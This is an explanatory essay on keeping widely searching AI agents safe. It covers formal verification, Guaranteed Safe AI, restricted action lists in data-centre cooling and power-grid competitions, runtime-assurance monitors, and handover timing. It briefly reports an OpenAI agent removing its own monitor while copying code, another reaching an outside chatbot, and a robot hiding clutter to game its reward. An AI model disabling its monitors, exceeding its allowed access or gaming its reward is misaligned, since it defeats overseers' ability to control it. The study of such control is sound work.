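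The models' predictions differ only where the data leave the answer open. If every record comes from the thermometer in the middle of the tank, all five models will predict that thermometer's reading and agree on about 126 °C for full steam, but their agreement doesn't show how hot the wall gets. A long search may also find plans for which the models happen to make the same mistake, much as it finds plans for which a single model's prediction is too low.

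In principle, a learner could keep every theory that fits the data and weight each by its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues favour approximations to this because many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. The exact calculation is usually too large for any computer, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximations to improve with more computing power. Better approximations would make the learner's stated uncertainty more accurate, provided the correct theory is among those it considers.

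### Conformal prediction and the problem of choosing

*Conformal prediction* turns a record of past errors into a guarantee without assuming that the model is any good. An engineer takes n batches that played no part in training and notes by how much the true wall temperature exceeded each prediction. If α is the risk the engineer will accept, q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the errors stand in order from smallest to largest. For a new batch with true temperature y and prediction ŷ,

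P(y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 batches and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. If q is 2 degrees, a new batch's true temperature will be at most 2 degrees above the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. This holds if the new batch comes from the same source as the others, because its error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, and so has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

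This 95% guarantee covers one new batch like the old ones. It holds for each plan before the agent chooses, but it doesn't apply to the plan the agent picks after comparing many. Suppose the agent compares 100 plans, each with a separate 5% chance of exceeding its bound. About five will exceed it, and if these are the plans that heat fastest, the agent will tend to pick one of them.

Engineers can restore a guarantee for all the candidates at once by dividing α by the number of candidates. That takes far more data, because the records must contain enough errors to estimate a much rarer event.

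| Plans compared | Chance that at least one exceeds its 95% bound | Past batches needed to cover all of them at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 40% | 199 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1,999 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | about 20 million |

A plant that makes ten batches a day would take about 200 days to collect 1,999 batches and about 5,500 years to collect 20 million. These numbers apply only if the agent's plans resemble the recorded ones, so a bound based on gentle steam would not hold for full steam.

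Engineers can also calibrate on the agent's own choices. The agent picks the plan it ranks highest for each of 99 separate batches, the plant runs these plans, and engineers use the errors to set the bound for the hundredth. Selection then affects old and new batches equally, so the guarantee holds for the plan the agent picks. But the plant must run 99 plans before the guarantee is available, and must start again whenever the agent or its set of options changes. This is practical for small trials of a few litres, but much less so where one bad plan could destroy the equipment.

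### Testing a simulator against the real thing

To check whether a simulator is good enough, engineers run the same plan in the simulator and on the real equipment and compare the measurements over time. They should keep some of these runs out of the data used to build the simulator, because any model fits the data it was built from well. They should also test plans that the agent favours, because even a hundred accurate predictions for plans that use little steam don't show that the simulator is accurate at full steam.

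A simulator can be crude and still be adequate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by supporters of formal methods, makes this point.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot went on to beat most human players. Nobody had proved how large the approximation's error could be, which is acceptable when the worst result is losing a point.

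For riskier equipment, engineers can alternate between searching and testing. The agent finds its best plan in the simulator, the engineers try a cautious version on the real equipment, and they correct the simulator before the agent searches again. Each correction removes an error that the agent's plan would have exploited, but its next plan may exploit another. The engineers can stop when several of the agent's best plans in a row perform as the simulator predicted, although this checks only what they measure.

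### What a proof about a neural network covers

A proof can cover infinitely many conditions instead of the few that tests sample. An early example concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It was originally a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware to store. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

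Earlier methods tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the inputs between the tested points unchecked. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searched whole ranges of inputs for a violation. Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If we know which units are passing numbers on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which software can solve easily. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of units passing numbers on or giving zero. *Reluplex* first looks for a violation without fixing the combination and divides the problem into cases only where it has to, so it can rule out most combinations without examining each one.

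The researchers checked ten properties, four of them on dozens of networks and the other six on a single network each. Of 171 checks, 130 proved that the property held, 36 found an input that violated it and five ran out of time. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under the specified conditions, and it held for all 42 networks tested. One violation exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The other 35 concerned a rule about distant aircraft, and the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the written property was wrong, an error the proof tool had helped people to notice.

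These proofs covered only how a network's output scores relate to its input numbers, so they did not establish that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. To prove that the aircraft won't collide, engineers also need a model of how both move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) added such a model and verified safety over whole encounters, but for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the real ones. Such a proof would still not cover faulty sensors or an aircraft that moves in a way the model excludes.

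The network in the aircraft may also differ slightly from the one in the proof. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double precision, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that an attacker could use such differences to hide behaviour that appears only on the deployed hardware. *Reluplex* used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that this meant its results were not fully guaranteed to be sound.

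### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from single components to the effects of an AI system on the world. Their proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines three parts with an AI that can itself remain a black box. A *world model* describes what would happen after each possible output of the AI. A *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

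"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have audited rank higher, followed by models proven to follow from the laws of physics. The paper ranks specifications similarly, from the intuitions of human judges up to a complete formal account of what people want. For the tank, an audited model of heat flow and a limit on the wall temperature would rank quite high.

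Unlike a reward, a specification of this kind must also be possible to satisfy completely. This matters for wide search because an agent that has satisfied the specification gains nothing by pushing further. An agent that has kept the wall below 130 °C has met the specification, whereas an agent rewarded for speed can always try to be faster.

Critics consider the world model the weak part. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal methods to show that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover was free of certain internal bugs, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Models of living things are even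 further from complete. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that splitting the task into three parts only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

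Supporters reply that a model can be imprecise and still be *sound*, meaning that all its predictions are true. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The real temperature could be 20 or 45 and the prediction would still be true. A reader's comment on Dickson's essay adds that the proposals often concern narrow questions that don't require simulating a human body, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens.

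This reply is convincing for quantities that the model includes, but a sound model can be too cautious to use unless engineers know the system in detail. Suppose they know only that the wall of the tank is never more than 24 degrees hotter than the thermometer reading. To keep the wall below 130 °C, the checker must hold the reading below 106 °C. The liquid then can't reach the required 110 °C, so the checker rejects even the operators' safe plan. If the engineers can show that the difference is at most 5 degrees under gentle steam and 10 under the tapering plan, both plans pass.

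The reply is weaker for effects that nobody thought to include. Supporters recommend monitoring the system and switching to a more cautious controller if the measurements differ from the predictions. But a monitor can't detect a mismatch in something it doesn't measure, such as the temperature at the wall.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world were predictable, in which case people could model it too. This doesn't quite follow, because an agent can do harm that it never predicted. Their stronger answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can criticise them.

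A safety guarantee can account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls as the run gets longer. ε also has to hold for the steps the agent actually takes, and engineers who estimated it from familiar situations would probably set it too low for an agent that searches widely.

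### What has happened since 2024

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialised machine learning for this purpose. General AI models were improving so fast that Dalrymple, then its director, expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

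*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) sets out the revised programme, which has moved £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. The programme no longer depends on countries agreeing in time that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Its first applications will be in cybersecurity. The document describes plans and reports no results from the programme itself, which is due to run until the end of 2027.

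Proofs will probably become much easier to produce, because an AI can search for a proof while a small, trusted program checks it, but this will not complete the list of limits. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that, as agents work, they should learn models that software can analyse formally. It cites early work on learned models with measurable error, but it is a research agenda and does not demonstrate the approach on real equipment.

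### Where the list can be nearly complete

Formal mathematics comes closest to having complete constraints and models. The rules of a proof system define it completely, so there is nothing outside them for the model to get wrong. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant and that the agent can't tamper with the checker. If both conditions hold, they don't need to limit how widely the agent searches.

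The constraints and models for a closed machine can be made fairly close to complete, as long as the machine runs within a stated range. A tank or a tokamak has a fixed number of controls, engineers can measure most of what happens inside, and someone who works there often knows the unwritten limits. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) with the Lausanne physicists might well have brought up the strain on the coils. But the constraints are complete only for conditions that people have studied. Engineers should therefore measure new conditions before they let the agent operate in them, and they have to repeat the HAZOP when they fit a larger valve.

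Constraints are much harder to make complete for a robot in a home. Engineers can write a fairly complete rule against collisions by assuming that a person may move in any direction up to some maximum speed. This makes the robot slow but doesn't require a theory of what people want. Most other household limits do require one. Dharna and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cupboards. Its owners could forbid that, but they would also have to anticipate every other wrong place it might put things, such as the laundry basket, the neighbour's porch or the bin.

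Open computer networks may be the worst case, because other people change them every day and an agent's actions can reach strangers. Single components are more promising. Ammann points to an earlier US defence programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA has considered a verified firewall as its first demonstration. Such a firewall would enforce its rules without bugs, but people would still have to write the rules. If the gap that let an OpenAI agent reach an outside chatbot in September was in the rules rather than the software, proving that the software followed the rules would not have closed it.

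## How much performance is lost when the search is restricted?

Every extra limit, safety margin or list of approved actions makes an agent easier to trust, but it may also rule out the plans that made the agent worth installing. In the heated tank, a limit that rules out full steam doesn't reduce performance, because full steam ruins the liquid. A rule that permits only the operators' gentle steam also rules out the tapering plan, which is safe and 15 minutes faster per batch.

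Only safe plans count towards the loss. If S is the set of plans that are really safe and R is the set that the limits allow, then

loss = (best score in S) − (best score in both S and R).

Engineers can rarely work out how well an unrestricted agent would perform on real equipment, because they would have to try plans that the limits exist to prevent. Published results almost always compare a restricted agent with the people or fixed rules it replaced. This shows how much the agent improved performance within the limits, but not how much more it would have improved without them.

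### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Google (2016) reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators had to check and carry out the recommendations themselves, which they found too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the equipment directly.

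Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use. Among the combinations that satisfied its safety constraints, the system chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre.

The system had eight safety mechanisms. It estimated its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the chosen actions against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked them again against its own limits. During operation, software monitored for violations and kept the cloud in constant communication with the equipment. If the system broke a limit, it switched automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer avoided sudden changes. The site's conventional rules served as a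 backup, and operators could override the system at any time.

Gamble and Gao also kept the system within a narrow operating range. They acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, but they don't say how much. Even so, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the system took control, and about 30% below nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional training data. A wider range doesn't seem to explain the gain, because they were still planning to widen it.

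Within the narrow range, the system also found methods that experts hadn't thought of. It surprised the operators by learning to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual. They had learned from the earlier version to spread the cooling load over more equipment instead of less.

The 10-point difference between 40% and 30% does not measure how much the restrictions reduced savings, because the 40% was the most the earlier system had saved and the 30% was an average for a different system. Both are the company's own figures, and a comparison with past performance can also reflect changes in equipment or demand. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticised the 2016 claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

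### Trials in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. The researchers adapted Google's method to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent and the existing rule-based controller alternated, usually daily, for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

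The agent operated under 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Even with only four values for each adjustable setting, there were about 10 million combinations. The limits on actions typically reduced these to about 100,000, so the agent found its savings in roughly 1% of the combinations.

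Ten neural networks then predicted the sensor readings for each remaining combination. The agent rejected a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation broke a limit, so the safety margin was wider where the networks disagreed more. The agent complied with the limits on sensor readings about as well as the rule-based controller did, but not perfectly.

Some of the limits were too strict. Several times, Luo and colleagues found that the rule-based controller had taken actions that the agent would have chosen if the limits had allowed it. They worked with Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, to relax these limits. At other times the limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. These cases are direct evidence that the restrictions excluded useful plans, although the trials were too short to measure the effect of individual changes.

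A poorly chosen limit can also waste energy without adding safety. In one case, water in a shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C), but the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the pipe's. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the pipe's thermometer showed 43°F, colder than necessary. The agent learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which a 45°F cap on the chiller setting would have prevented. But this was safe only if the pipe's thermometer was accurate. If the chiller's was right, the water was at 47°F, over the limit.

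The agent saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that this was because the equipment was running close to capacity, which left little to optimise. Extra limits would probably reduce the savings least in those conditions and most in mild weather, when the plant has many ways to provide the same cooling.

Restrictions can also slow an agent's learning. The rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout its records, so networks trained on these records could predict energy use well while ignoring the settings. This made them useless for choosing between settings. The networks learned some important relationships only when the researchers trained them solely on data from the agent's own, more varied operation, even though the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data. An agent that never leaves established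 practice would have no such data to learn from.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. Zhan et al. (2025) later trained an agent on past records and ran it for 2,000 hours in a working data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that the agent cut cooling energy by 14–21% without violating safety or operating limits. Four of the paper's authors work for a company, Global Data Solutions, so the assessment is not fully independent.

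*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes another method that imitates existing practice, then corrects unsafe actions in a separate step. The method had far fewer temperature violations than an agent restrained only through its reward, and still saved substantial power. The review also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real operation. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not reliably predict what another site could save.

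### Two drives on Mars

Restricting the search does not reduce performance if the aim is only to match what people already do. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had this aim when they used Anthropic's model Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA JPL, 2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later.

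A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so people can't steer the rover as it moves. They send it a series of waypoints, and it avoids obstacles between them. Mistakes can be permanent. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. Claude identified rocks and sand ripples in images taken from orbit, laid out a path in ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

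Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers needed to make only minor changes to Claude's planned route. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, so they divided the route more precisely. Claude hadn't seen these photographs, although NASA JPL says it used the same images and data as human planners. A reviewer with separate information could therefore improve a plan that was already good.

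The engineers estimate that this method will halve route-planning time, but neither organisation has published a measurement. Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. If each drive had the same independent chance of failure, two successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence.

The drives are useful evidence for outside checking because they tested whether JPL could validate an AI's plan. They provide almost no evidence about wide search, because nobody asked Claude for a route that human drivers would not have considered. If it had proposed a much shorter route across unfamiliar ground, the reviewers might have had good reason to reject it, but doing so would have lost the benefit of wider search.

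### The many ways to connect a power grid

Power grids are a better test because human operators use only a small part of a very large set of possible solutions. High-voltage lines meet at substations, where each line, generator or group of customers connects to one of several metal bars, called busbars. If engineers connect everything to the same bar, electricity can flow freely between all the connections. If they divide the connections between two bars, the substation acts as two separate junctions, which changes how power flows through the surrounding grid. This can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost, whereas power companies usually want payment for changing their output.

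A substation with n connections and two bars has 2ⁿ possible arrangements. Half are mirror images of the others, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct ones, or 512 for ten connections. A grid with 20 such substations has 512²⁰ combinations, about 10⁵⁴, although many would be useless or would disconnect somebody from the grid.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that detailed simulation takes a lot of computation, so operators often rely on experience when they need to act quickly. Conventional optimisation methods also work poorly with so many combinations. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE therefore launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which AI agents control simulated grids.

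*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition. Agents had to supply every customer for a simulated week and could act every five minutes. One track tested them against sudden line failures, and the other against unfamiliar mixes of renewable and conventional power. Agents had over 70,000 separate actions available and could also adjust the output of power stations.

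The simulator enforced the main safety limit by disconnecting any line that stayed too long above the maximum power it could carry without overheating. The disconnected line's power then moved to other lines, which could also overload and cause a blackout. Agents could simulate the immediate effect of an action before taking it. The top ten teams in each track all used this check, and Marot and colleagues conclude that the teams using reinforcement learning did not fully trust it to make decisions alone.

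### Short lists of actions

Every team in the 2020 competition cut the list of 70,000 actions to 1,000 or fewer. The table compares several leading entries from 2020 and 2021. An agent that did nothing would score 0 for running the grid, and one that completed every week would score at least 80. In 2021, 30% of the score depended on warning an operator before a failure.

| Competition | Place | Actions considered | Score |
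|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, varying energy mix | 1st | 1,000 | 51.1 |
| 2020, varying energy mix | 2nd | 200 | 49.3 |
| 2020, line failures | 1st | 1,000 | 59.3 |
| 2020, line failures | 2nd | about 200 | 46.9 |
| 2021, with alarms | 2nd | 208 | 47.6 |
| 2021, with alarms | 3rd | over 70,000 | 46.8 |

In 2021, an agent that considered 208 actions scored slightly higher than one that considered the full set. The team that placed third that year kept every action to avoid losing good ones. The next year, it cut its list to 2,000 and won. The agents differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of a shorter list, but they make a large loss of performance seem unlikely.

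Learning to use the actions well probably mattered more than having many of them. One team's agent scored about 40 when it imitated a simple program with around 200 actions, and close to 50 after reinforcement learning taught it to plan ahead with the same actions. The winner of the line-failures track also gained about ten points late in the competition by changing its training method.

The way teams made their lists helps explain why they lost so little performance. The runner-up in 2021 took its 208 actions from the team that came second in the 2020 line-failures track. That earlier team had a program try the full set in simulation, where a blackout did no harm, and kept the actions the program used. The working agent received only those actions. People could examine 208 actions individually, but not 70,000. The list can also include useful actions that no operator has tried, which would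 be unavailable to an agent restricted to what operators already do.

A short list may still lack an action that would prevent a rare disaster. In 2020, there were nine test weeks out of 24 in the line-failures track that no agent completed, and seven out of 24 in the other track. Nobody knows whether actions missing from the lists could have prevented some of these blackouts. The winners of the 2023 competition tried to reduce this risk by building their list from three searches: one for ordinary overloads, one for attacks on lines, and one for preparing the grid before an attack.

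Van der Sar and colleagues explain that real operators must also normally ensure the grid would remain secure if any single component failed. The competition rules didn't require this, although sudden line failures gave agents a reason to prepare for it. Some actions that worked in the competition would therefore be unacceptable on a real grid, and the scores don't measure how well the agents would do without them.

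### Warning the operator

In the 2021 competition, agents could raise an alarm to get an operator's attention when they expected to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) modelled that attention as a budget of up to three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the agent regained 1.5 units a day while it raised no alarms. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, so that an operator would have time to study the problem.

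The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of its eight. In the winner's other three failures, the alarm came too late, only ten minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

Their further experiments suggest that a more active agent can be harder to supervise. They gave the same alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that tried to correct overloads. The passive agent gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 cases, and the active agent did so in 10. With a better rule, these numbers rose to 21 and 13. An overload nearly always leads to failure if the agent is passive, but an active agent often fixes it, so an overload alone is a poor reason for an active agent to call for help. A narrower set of actions might make failures easier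 to predict, but the experiment didn't test this.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on the same simulator, adds standard tasks and a version with explicit safety constraints. Researchers could use it to run the same agent with and without a constraint, which would measure the performance loss much more directly than comparing competing teams.

### Measuring the loss

Some restrictions barely reduce performance, or even improve it. The route checks in *SAFEHARNESS* raised both safety and task completion, and grid agents did well with less than 2% of the available actions. Other restrictions clearly reduce performance. Google acknowledged this, and it was evident in the building trials, where the rule-based controller took actions that the agent's limits ruled out. In Lausanne, the tokamak controller still worked, using a different method, after the team removed the extra coils, but nobody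 has published a comparison of the two versions.

Engineers could estimate the lost performance by recording each plan that a limit blocks and the improvement the agent predicted from it. This estimate will usually be too high because of the optimizer's curse, and because some of the blocked plans would have been unsafe anyway. For the tank, this method would give a loss of 15 minutes a batch from ruling out full steam, when the real loss is zero.

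For a limit that engineers can adjust gradually, the price λ from Lagrangian training provides another estimate. If training settles on a steady price, λ is approximately

(change in the best score) / (change in the limit)

for a small change. If the agent loses one point per minute and λ is 2 points per degree, raising the temperature limit by one degree would save about two minutes. A λ of zero means that a slightly looser limit would bring no benefit, so engineers can leave it alone. A high λ identifies a limit worth studying more closely, but also one that the agent has a strong incentive to approach. Before relaxing such a limit, engineers need especially good evidence that it is stricter than safety requires.

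## Can control be handed back safely and in time?

Engineers could keep more of an agent's performance by restraining it only when it comes close to danger. A simpler controller would then take over, as the site's conventional rules do for Google's cooling agent. This works only if the takeover happens while the simpler controller can still keep the system safe. A person can also take over, but people are slower than software and may be out of practice.

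### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the standard arrangement, his *Simplex architecture*. It has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler one that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The term *runtime assurance* covers this and other ways of protecting a system while it operates, including safety filters.

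*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct.

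Physical systems are harder because nobody can throw away a bad result and start again. The monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct, either. Sha's solution is to judge the state that the command leads to. The monitor allows any command, however strange, if the trusted controller could still recover afterwards. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. In simpler notation, x is the present state, u is the agent's command, F(x, u) is the predicted next state, and R is the set of *recoverable states*, from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe. The monitor sends

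u if F(x, u) is in R, and the trusted controller's command otherwise.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight-control software. The normal controller is complex and performs very well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one can keep it stable.

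The complex component must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the trusted controller, and both must run on time. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor while copying code broke the first condition. Engineers differ on how much to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school that thoroughly verifies the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Another does not assume that the backup is safe. It keeps the latest backup course that the software found to be safe, as a predictive safety filter does.

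### How early the monitor has to switch

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² stops in

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.

If the handover takes t seconds, the car covers another 20t metres before it starts to brake.

| Delay before braking | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 31.6 m/s |
| 2 s | 80 m | 23.2 m/s |
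| 5 s | 140 m | 15.3 m/s |

A slow handover therefore reduces performance as well as safety. If sensors can detect obstacles 100 metres ahead, a car that brakes instantly and automatically can safely go about twice as fast as one that relies on a driver who needs five seconds to take over.

These distances also assume that the car keeps a steady speed during the handover. If the agent accelerates at 3 m/s² for two seconds before the brakes come on, the car reaches 26 m/s and needs about 114 metres to stop instead of 80. Looking only one step ahead would miss this, so the monitor has to predict where the system could be at the end of the handover if the agent gives the worst commands it can in the meantime.

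### Why unusual plans leave less room

In the heated tank, the fallback might be to close the steam valve, but heat stored in the jacket would still warm the liquid at the wall. Suppose this adds 2 degrees under gentle steam and 15 under full steam. To keep the wall below 130 °C, the monitor must close the valve before the wall reaches 128 °C under gentle steam, or 115 °C under full steam. At 120 °C under full steam, the wall is still within its limit, but the fallback can no longer save the batch because the wall would go on to reach 135 °C.

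An agent that searches widely for speed will tend to find plans that are hard to stop, because stored heat and high speed help a process finish sooner but also make it harder to interrupt. The agent has no reason to leave room for recovery unless its objective or constraints require it.

The fallback may also be untested in the conditions the agent chooses. Twenty-five years of service is strong evidence that a controller works in ordinary flight, but much weaker evidence that it works in a manoeuvre no pilot has tried. Engineers then have to test the fallback in the new conditions or have the monitor keep the agent out of them. If the monitor keeps the agent out, the recoverable region restricts the search much as a list of approved actions does.

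The way engineers describe that region can restrict the search further. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) discusses a common method that approximates the region with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. The monitor can quickly check whether a state lies in an ellipsoid, but in nonlinear systems the method leaves out many states from which the trusted controller could recover. The loss can grow quickly with the number of quantities needed to describe the state. For example, the largest circle inside a square leaves out 21% of the square, while the largest ball inside an eight-dimensional cube leaves out over 98% of the cube.

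### Tests on a fighter jet

The best-known test of a learned controller under this kind of protection used the X-62A VISTA, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's modified F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that AI agents flew it in close-range mock combat against human-piloted F-16s. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the AI taught itself to fight instead of learning from hundreds of pilots' reports, so established tactics did not limit its search.

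The programme made 21 test flights, starting with defensive manoeuvres before moving to nose-to-nose attacks. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but according to Kohler, they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also kept its older system of "safety trips". The Air Current reports that engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s, that it monitors more than 200 limits, and that the AI upgrades did not change it.

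At close range, automatic protection probably mattered more than the safety pilots. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which is hardly enough time for a person to notice and correct a mistake.

The flights are good evidence that a self-taught controller can operate inside old, well-tested limits, but weaker evidence of how well it would have behaved without those limits, because Kohler does not report whether the automatic trips ever intervened.

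Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer form of protection on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at once. The present state counts as recoverable if the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within every limit and complete successfully. The software then blends the pilot's command with the backup command and gives the backup a weight of

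λ = e^(−βm),

where m is the smallest margin in the prediction and β sets how early the backup starts to take effect. Far from any limit, the pilot has almost complete control. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. The pilot therefore feels a gradual correction instead of a sudden switch.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn. An aircraft with speed V and bank angle φ turns with a radius of V² / (g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a bank angle of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km at 200 m/s and 5.3 km at 300 m/s. An agent flying at 300 m/s must therefore start turning away from a boundary at more than twice the distance needed at 200 m/s.

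Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, although the measured acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. If the tests were independent, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. The software's model ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a single point.

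An agent practising against this software in simulation could try far more ways to get past it than a pilot can in five flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested similar protection on a simulated X-62A flown by a controller trained with reinforcement learning. However, that controller had learned to hold level flight, so the test did not involve a search for unusual manoeuvres.

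### How long people take to resume control

Researchers have measured human takeover most often in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

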